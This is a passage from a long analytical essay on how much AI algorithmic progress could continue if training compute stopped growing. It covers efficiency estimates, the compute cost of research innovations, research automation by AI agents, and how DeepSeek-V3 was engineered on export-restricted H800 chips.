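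Forethought adds another reason to be careful with the 13%. If different ideas become useful at different scales, what researchers found at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of what remains to be found at the scale of today's largest runs, 10²⁶ FLOP or more. If scaling stopped there, researchers might have many unexplored ideas within reach or only a few, and how much compute they would need to find them is a separate question.

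### How much of the gain is better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which several critics think is the source of the largest gains. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter text from the whole web, generate more with other models, and pay experts to write examples. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

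Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of publicly documented model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

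Together, the two kinds of improvement gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× in six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so they seem to overlap somewhat here too. But 57% a year is still much more than the 13% left over from Gundlach's figures, and it came without any growth in compute.

Improving training data also has limits. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were subsets of the same web crawl, and developers can only refine a fixed stock of text so far. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training, which could extend the supply.

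Careful data selection may also matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb almost anything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, filtering, unlike the transformer, is most useful in small training runs, which many developers would be limited to after a bust.

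Patel and Han also warn against treating their 3.7× as the full value of better model designs. Much of the research on model design went into making larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and within memory limits as models grew. A developer whose runs had stopped growing would need less of this work and could move researchers to something else.

Byrnes (2026) makes a similar point about engineering in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Each time a company moves to newer chips or a larger cluster, its engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips as busy as before. On unchanged hardware, the same effort would make training cheaper, and he guesses it could cut the cost to about a third even after the easy improvements are gone. This would count mostly as extra C from the same chips, and it could happen only once, because no chip can be busy more than 100%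 of the time.

Byrnes is sceptical of fast rates in general. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or at most about 30% a year. He admits he has never trained a language model, and his figures are guesses. But he checks them against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019.

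That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes attributes about 6× of it to cheaper hardware, 8× to better data, 5× to better learning algorithms and 2.5× to better engineering, though only the total was measured. Excluding cheaper hardware, the improvement is about 100×, or 1.9× a year, for a model of fixed ability.

The table compares these rates with the broader estimates. The entries based on Gundlach, Mertens and Byrnes are annual averages calculated from their totals.

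| Source | What the estimate counts | Period | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, first version | Model design and training methods, without the transformer and Chinchilla | 2017–2025 | 1.13× |
| Patel and Han | Public model designs and data, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Byrnes | Cost of matching GPT-2, without cheaper hardware | 2019–2026 | 1.9× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average gain across developers on MMLU-Pro | early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5× |
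| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | early 2026 | 10× |

Estimates of the gain are higher when they include more kinds of improvement. The three lowest rates come from small models and leave out post-training almost entirely, so they are probably too low for the frontier. The two highest come from years when developers' compute was growing fast, so they may be too high for a period when compute stops growing.

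Mertens and colleagues also found that compute mattered most for the best models. In their data on 809 models, the training compute of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold between 2023 and early 2025, while gains shared by all developers were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Larger training runs alone could account for the entire rise in the top score. They conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate. But outsiders can only estimate the compute used to train GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, and the study's data stop in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming the leading models.

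### What post-training and mixture of experts might add

Reasoning models are the largest recent advance that the pretraining studies don't cover. Developers make them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, the early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a 10× increase in training compute. Anthropic has estimated post-training progress at 3× a year but called the figure informal and gave no reasoning for it. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to make much better estimates.

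Reinforcement learning may depend on scale. If a model never solves a problem, training has no successful attempts to reinforce, so the method works badly on models below a certain size. Forethought also notes that small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. It thinks a strong dependence on scale is likely, but found no experiment that settles the question.

If compute stopped growing, a threshold of this kind would matter less than a gain that keeps growing with model size, because today's frontier models are already large enough for reinforcement learning to work. A new developer with little compute would be worse off, since it might not reach the threshold.

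Mixture of experts could make past progress look even more dependent on compute. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with at most a 2× gain at any scale. Forethought cites two papers that found much larger gains over ordinary transformers, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. Mixture of experts accounts for most of the 2.6× gain that seemed independent of scale, so the progress possible without more compute may be even smaller. The methods that make DeepSeek's version efficient came after the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

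### A year of progress without larger training runs

Epoch AI observed that capabilities rose for about a year while training compute grew little, which looks like a small-scale version of a compute freeze. Scale-dependent innovations can't explain that rise, because their gains grow only when training runs do. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause. If so, developers could expect to keep improving their models for at least a while after their training runs stopped growing.

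But total compute kept growing. Training compute here covers only the run that produces a finished model, which is a small part of the compute a developer uses for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other runs that never became products. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3× a year.

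Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of R&D compute, spends 10 of them on its final run, and triples the total over the year without enlarging that run. The compute left for everything else rises from 90 units to 290. The developer could then test more than three times as many ideas, or test them in larger models, but its compute would seem not to have grown to anyone who looked only at the final run. No leading developer has published its figures for that year, but so many new chips were arriving that experiment compute probably grew a great deal.

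The compute used for reinforcement learning probably grew as well, but outsiders seldom know what share of a training run it makes up. If that share were 5%, a developer could expand it tenfold and raise the total by only 45%, which is well within the error of most outside estimates. Patel and Han believe that much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which raises their scores but isn't counted in any measure of training compute.

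AI agents are also using a growing share of research compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share going to its own coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

The year is therefore good evidence that frontier models can improve without larger final training runs, but weak evidence that they would improve as fast if the stock of chips stopped growing. A developer could then still expand its experiments or its reinforcement learning, but only by using chips that would otherwise serve customers or train its next model.

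## Thirty-six innovations: how much compute discovery takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers need to develop better training methods. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

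Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether governments could slow AI by capping the compute developers may use, and concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. An investment bust would limit compute somewhat as a cap would, so the same figures help show how much research could continue through one.

### How Barnett estimated the costs

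Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. The list contains innovations the developers used in these models and their direct predecessors, whether or not the original papers were famous. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including the ablations.

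Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need many chips at once but only briefly. Nine of the 36 used almost no FLOP. Most of these are ways of spreading a training run over many chips. They leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so a team with the chips can check them in a few steps. The most demanding used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27, compute per innovation grew about 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1×. Barnett sums this up as a yearly doubling. The performance per dollar of chips grew only about 1.3× a year over the period, so researchers were also spending more.

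### A cheap discovery and a costly one

Byte-pair encoding, from 2015, is one of the innovations on the list that took the least compute to develop. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. To choose the pieces, byte-pair encoding starts from single characters, finds the pair that occurs side by side most often in a large body of text, and merges it into one new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as single pieces and rare words as several, so a model can handle a word that wasn't in its training data. Academic researchers in Britain developed the method for machine translation with 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take one H100 running at 30% of full speed about eight hours. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use it.

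Multi-token prediction, from April 2024, took the most compute. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. With multi-token prediction, it also learns to predict several tokens after that, which gives it more to learn from at each point in the text. The experiments in the original paper took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, about 43,000 times as much as byte-pair encoding and enough to occupy a thousand H100s for two weeks. DeepSeek then used another 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP on its own version.

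The table puts these two beside four others from Barnett's list. The times again assume an H100 at 30% of full speed.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 8 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 days |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 days |
| Grouped-query attention (smaller memory needs) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 74 days |
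| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 11 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 41 years |

Even the innovations that took a lot of compute used little compared with a modern training run. Barnett's figures for all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could perform in two months. Grok 4's training run took more than 300 times as much. If discovery required only the compute used in published experiments, a freeze or even a severe cut would leave plenty for research.

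### What the total leaves out

Published papers report the experiments behind a success but seldom include failed ideas or early rough trials, so Barnett calls the estimates a lower bound on the compute researchers used. If there were a hundred failures for every success, and each used as much compute as the success did, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still less than a third of Grok 4's training run. But nobody outside the leading developers knows the real ratio, and the list is missing those developers' own discoveries because they don't publish them.

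The original paper is also seldom the last test, because developers usually want to see someone else's idea work in their own models before using it in a large training run. Fill-in-the-middle, for example, trains a model to supply the missing text between two passages. The work in the paper that introduced it used 6.55 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek later used 8.64 × 10²² FLOP to check it.

The innovations that took less compute tend to be older. Eighteen of the 36 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, but none of the eight from 2024 did, and seven of those eight took more than 6 × 10²². Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. That result is weaker because the list gives hardware speed for only 23 of the innovations and omits it for nine of the eleven that took the most compute.

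The compute used per discovery may have risen because the easy discoveries had already been made, or because researchers had more chips and used them. Barnett's data don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters in a bust. If each new discovery needs 2.5 times as much compute as a year earlier, a laboratory with a fixed amount of experiment compute could make 40% as many discoveries after one year and 16% as many after two. If researchers were merely using what they had, they could go back to smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett expects some of this if compute is capped, along with more interest in methods that suit small systems.

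If the past trend continued, the typical innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s by 2028, more than most universities could obtain. A frontier developer with a million H100s could run more than 9,000 such projects a year if it did nothing else. So even if the rising compute requirements were unavoidable, a freeze would take some years to stop its research.

Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by the size of their gains. A cap that blocked half of the list could block nearly all of the gain or hardly any of it, depending on which innovations it blocked. The transformer, by far the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, was among the discoveries that took the least compute. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. The Chinchilla correction, the next largest gain, took about 2,600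 times as much compute.

The transformer shows that small experiments can produce a discovery that is worth far more in large training runs. But it is only one example, so we can't conclude that great ideas generally take little compute to find.

### Why small experiments can mislead

An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said this is common with new methods. Some ideas also fail in small models but work in large ones. This may be worse, because researchers who see no benefit in a small test will probably drop the idea.

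Two imaginary methods show the problem. Method X has a gain of 1.5× in a small test, but its gain shrinks by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. Method Y starts at 0.9×, slightly worse than no change, but its gain grows by 30% with every tenfold increase. In a training run 10,000 times larger than the test, the gains are

X: 1.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.98

Y: 0.9 × 1.3⁴ ≈ 2.6

A researcher who tested at one size would keep X and throw away Y. Tests at three sizes, each ten times larger than the last, would show whether each gain grew or shrank with size. Together they would take 111 times as much compute as the smallest test, and the researcher would still have to assume that the trend continued for another factor of 100.

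Multi-query attention is a real case of the same kind. It reduces the memory that a transformer needs for attention, the step in which the model relates each word to the words before it. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models were large enough to be limited by memory. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) uses it as an example of a compute-dependent advance, one that brings little benefit, or even does harm, until the training run is large. A compute-independent advance helps in both small and large runs.

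Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted advances since 2017 into these two groups and tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5×. For compute-dependent advances, mainly the transformer and its derivatives, they took gains of 10× to 50× from earlier studies. Josephson guesses that the compute-dependent group accounts for about 99% of the total historical gain, and argues that such advances take a lot of compute to develop and validate.

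The evidence for that last step is thin. The team ran its own tests at only one model size, so the classification is based mostly on which methods appear in large models. The experiments also left out post-training and improvements in data. Barnett's figure for the transformer shows that an advance can take little compute to invent even when its benefits are compute-dependent. Most of the compute was used later, to find out how far the benefits extended.

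Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress did not slow as runs at true frontier scale became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer may now use hundreds of H100s. Such tests could be large enough to reveal most compute-dependent advances. If so, a frontier developer could keep finding them during a freeze with the chips it already has, but a university or a startup could not.

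A freeze would help in one respect. When training runs grow several-fold a year, researchers have to predict how a method will behave in a run larger than any before it. If the largest run stopped growing, they would know what size to design for, and a method that worked in last year's model would probably still work in this year's.

They could also test some ideas on existing models. The paper on grouped-query attention, a later relative of multi-query attention, converted models that others had already trained instead of training new ones from scratch. This helps explain why Barnett's estimate for the paper is fairly low. Large models would still be available after a bust, but this approach only works for changes that can be made after training.

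### Can researchers replace experiments?

With fewer chips, a developer might hire more or better researchers to plan each experiment carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting compute, and the amount of compute used for research.

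Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If researchers and compute can easily replace each other, a company will switch to compute when wages rise and compute gets cheaper. If it needs both in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe, it will hardly react. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the basic version of the study,

ln(K / H) = constant + σ · ln(w / r)

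where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company raises its compute per employee by σ%. Above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. At zero, the proportions are fixed.

Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58 with this equation. Suppose that compute and researchers start out equally important and the company loses half of its research compute in a bust. At that σ, its total research effort would fall by about 27%, and it could make up the loss by employing 62% more researchers. With a σ of zero, research effort would fall by half and no amount of hiring would help.

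Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than a certain amount of compute. Each of these experiments takes more compute as the models grow. Under this assumption, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value that means fixed proportions.

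A simplified example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose that over some years the price of compute falls to a tenth relative to wages, while the largest training run and a company's compute per researcher both grow 100-fold. Measured in compute, the company has responded strongly to the lower price, with a σ of 2. But a frontier-size experiment now takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it has become ten times more expensive. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before despite the higher price, so σ is zero when measured in experiments.

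Some statistical evidence counts against the higher estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the training run to the equation should not have changed σ much, but σ changed completely. The estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

The lower estimate has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts only a tenth of R&D compute in final training runs, which implies a very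 different ratio. An error that was the same every year would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could produce either result.

The lower estimate is also less alarming for a freeze than it seems. In that version of the model, progress depends on the ratio of research compute to the compute used in a frontier training run. A freeze stops both from growing, so the number of frontier-size experiments stays the same. Better methods do not increase that number, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final run by the same factor. Research would suffer more if a developer short of money kept its final run large and cut spending on experiments.

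Researchers can also learn more from the same compute by extrapolating better from small experiments. If they can learn as much from a test at a thousandth of full size as from a full-size one, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but people or AI systems might improve it, and scarce compute would give them a reason to try.

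### AI researchers need chips too

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, when people still did nearly all AI research. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal research platform, though none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

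OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that in mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers, up from less than one before June. People still chose the research priorities and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The agents seem to have made research considerably faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Its estimates range from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4×. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth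 in training compute does not explain it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

This is the best reason to think that algorithmic progress could speed up during a bust. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing for another year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress that fast would come before a bust had much effect on the supply of chips, because data centers already under construction would still be opening. But Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly while METR studied the company, so the result can't show how well agents would do with a fixed supply of compute.

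Agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments. Whitfill and Wu write a developer's total research labour as

L = H + A · K / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K now stands for the compute that runs AI researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If K shrinks, the developer loses researchers as well as experiments. OpenAI's median researcher was already using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices that customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. After a bust, a developer that needed cash might prefer to sell that inference.

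Laboratories can usually find other uses for their chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Researchers have recently used models of automated research to study whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no new chips or people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that AI would have to learn new kinds of research tasks fast enough to keep the tasks left to humans from limiting progress. It would also have to need less and less compute to run, at a fast enough rate for a fixed stock of chips to support enough AI researchers. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, so abundant work on some tasks only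 partly makes up for a shortage on others.

The second condition is harder to meet. With Tadepalli's central figures, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 required for the process to sustain itself. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs.

The central figure for efficiency combines four estimates. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, is only about 9% a year because it excludes scale-dependent innovations. Used alone, it would mean that each doubling of research effort raised efficiency by 7 or 8%, which is far too little. But that estimate covers model training, and Tadepalli relies more on the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, which has fallen about 3.2× a year, though developers achieved that rate while their compute was growing.

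Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly excludes experiment compute. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute, and each experiment takes 8 units to run and 2 units for the agents who design and analyse it. The developer can complete 10 experiments, or about 12.5 if the agents needed almost no compute. If it lost half its chips, it could complete 5 experiments with the original agents and about 6.25 with the more efficient ones.

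Agents would help far more if they made the experiments themselves smaller. If better planning cut each experiment from 8 units to 3, the developer could complete 10 on half the chips. Agents could plausibly do this in several ways, such as catching errors before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and extrapolating from smaller tests. OpenAI's agents already monitor runs and fix faults in research infrastructure. In August its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025.

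OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot over that period, so the count does not show whether agents got more out of each chip or just used more chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other obstacles. A bust would make it more important still, because there could be more and more agents with ideas to test but no more chips to test them on.

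## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a strong model on restricted chips

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that beat Meta's largest Llama on most tests while using less than a tenth as much training compute. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1. US law barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips at the time, so many people concluded that better methods can make up for missing hardware. Investors drew a similar conclusion, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

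DeepSeek published far more about its methods than its American rivals did, so V3 and R1 are the best-documented case of a developer working under a chip shortage, though the shortage was milder than it looked.

### The chip controls and DeepSeek's stock

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for Chinese customers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a server, carries 400 gigabytes a second in the H800 and 900 in the H100. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but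 hardly at all for AI. It matches the H100 in the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI training uses.

A year later the Commerce Department stopped using link speed as a criterion, which extended the ban to the H800. DeepSeek and its parent company could therefore buy H800s legally for about a year, and A100s before that. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fast links but only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed. In December 2024 the US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

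DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025). *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting cluster of 10,000 A100s. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H800, so the cluster had the raw speed of more than 3,000 H800s, compared with the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

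Outsiders can only estimate how many chips DeepSeek has. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20, and had invested over $500 million in chips. If many of these were H20s, the count overstates what DeepSeek could train with. Data Center Dynamics reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the stock was a mix of chips the US had never banned, chips that arrived before a ban, and some that were probably smuggled. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for stricter controls.

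High-Flyer paid for all this. It had once managed over 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) and still managed around $8 billion, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Liang said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that he had no plans to raise outside capital. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, naming the chip bans instead. He also estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best for the same result, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute needed and weaker data doubled it again.

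### Mixture of experts saves calculation and adds traffic

V3's largest saving comes from mixture of experts. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, 61 in V3. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, every token uses every parameter.

In all but its first three layers, V3 has 257 small networks, called experts, in place of one large one. One expert processes every token. A router calculates how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the best eight. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches. As a result, each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

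Routers tend to overload a few experts while others get little use and learn little. Developers usually penalize uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative in which DeepSeek adds a small bias to each expert's routing score. DeepSeek lowers the bias after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raises it after a step with too few. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count.

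Mixture of experts doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between servers. Without countermeasures, this traffic would have taken about as long as the calculation. Mixture of experts therefore made the H800's slow links a bigger problem than they would have been for a dense model.

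### How DeepSeek kept the chips busy

DeepSeek dealt with the traffic mainly by communicating and calculating at the same time. If a step needs one second of calculation and one second of communication, doing one after the other takes two seconds per batch of tokens. If the chips calculate on one batch while another is in transit, they finish a batch about every second.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. The forward pass produces the model's predictions, and the backward pass computes how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe breaks both passes into small steps and arranges them so that the chips transfer data for one batch while doing calculations for the other. It needs two copies of the parameters in memory. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units solely to move data.

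DeepSeek also reduced traffic between servers by limiting the router to experts in at most four of the eight servers for each token. Each chip's link to other servers carries 50 gigabytes a second, while NVLink, which connects the chips within a server, carries about 160 in practice. A token crosses the slower link once for each server it visits, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips. In the worst case, the limit halves the crossings from eight to four. H100 clusters can have equally slow links between servers, so the limit would help there too.

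DeepSeek's clearest adaptation to the H800 was to train without tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations of a single layer among the chips of a server and requires them to exchange results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues explain that NVLink at less than half speed made this inefficient. DeepSeek then had to save memory in other ways, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

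### Fewer bits and a smaller memory

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed and halves the memory they need. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. In the format DeepSeek chose, the largest value is 448 and the smallest positive one is about 0.002. If a table of numbers contains a single value of 4,480, a program has to divide the whole table by ten to make it fit. An entry of 0.005 then becomes 0.0005, which rounds to zero.

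DeepSeek solved this by scaling small groups of numbers separately, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters, so that an outlier affects only its own group. DeepSeek also had to work around a flaw in its chips, which round too coarsely when they add up many 8-bit products. The H100 has the same flaw, so export controls did not cause it. In one test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

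Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a model generates text. For every earlier token, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it needn't recalculate them for each new word. It does this separately for each attention head, one of many parallel copies of the attention step. V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers per list, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values, and 64 more that carry the token's position. At two bytes per number, the total over all layers is

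576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

or about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. The saving does little for pretraining, but it makes long answers cheaper, which also helps with reinforcement learning. Liang recalled that the idea began with one young researcher, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

| Technique | Main saving | Relation to the H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | Pays on any chip, but needs good links |
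| Multi-head latent attention | Memory during inference | Pays on any chip |
| 8-bit training | Calculation time and memory | Pays on any chip with 8-bit arithmetic, including the H100 |
| Overlapping communication and calculation | Waiting time | Pays on any large cluster, and more where links are slow |
| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | Tuned to DeepSeek's cluster, but useful on others |
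| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic within a server | Direct response to the slower NVLink |

Most of these techniques would have been useful even without export controls. Epoch AI similarly expects multi-head latent attention, the load-balancing method and the shared expert to improve models even at scales nobody has tried yet.

### The compute behind V3

A common rule of thumb gives the compute of a training run from the number of active parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

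C = 6 × N × D

Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when training works out the adjustments. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens,

C = 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which gives

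C = 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Llama therefore took 11.5 times as much compute. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the difference comes from V3's smaller number of active parameters. The other techniques don't affect this comparison, because they change how fast the chips do the work and how much the model costs to run after training.

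DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, although some observers suspected that it had used more chips than it admitted. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, including some work in the attention step that the rule of thumb leaves out. That makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for that stage, so each chip must have averaged about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Zhao and colleagues measured almost exactly that rate on the cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours for training, not far below the 2.8 million reported.

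Most of the work was in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed of 16-bit, so the 39% means the chips ran at only about a fifth of their theoretical maximum. The 8-bit format and the overlapping kept a poorly connected cluster reasonably productive, but they did not make an H800 do the work of several H100s.

### What $5.6 million bought

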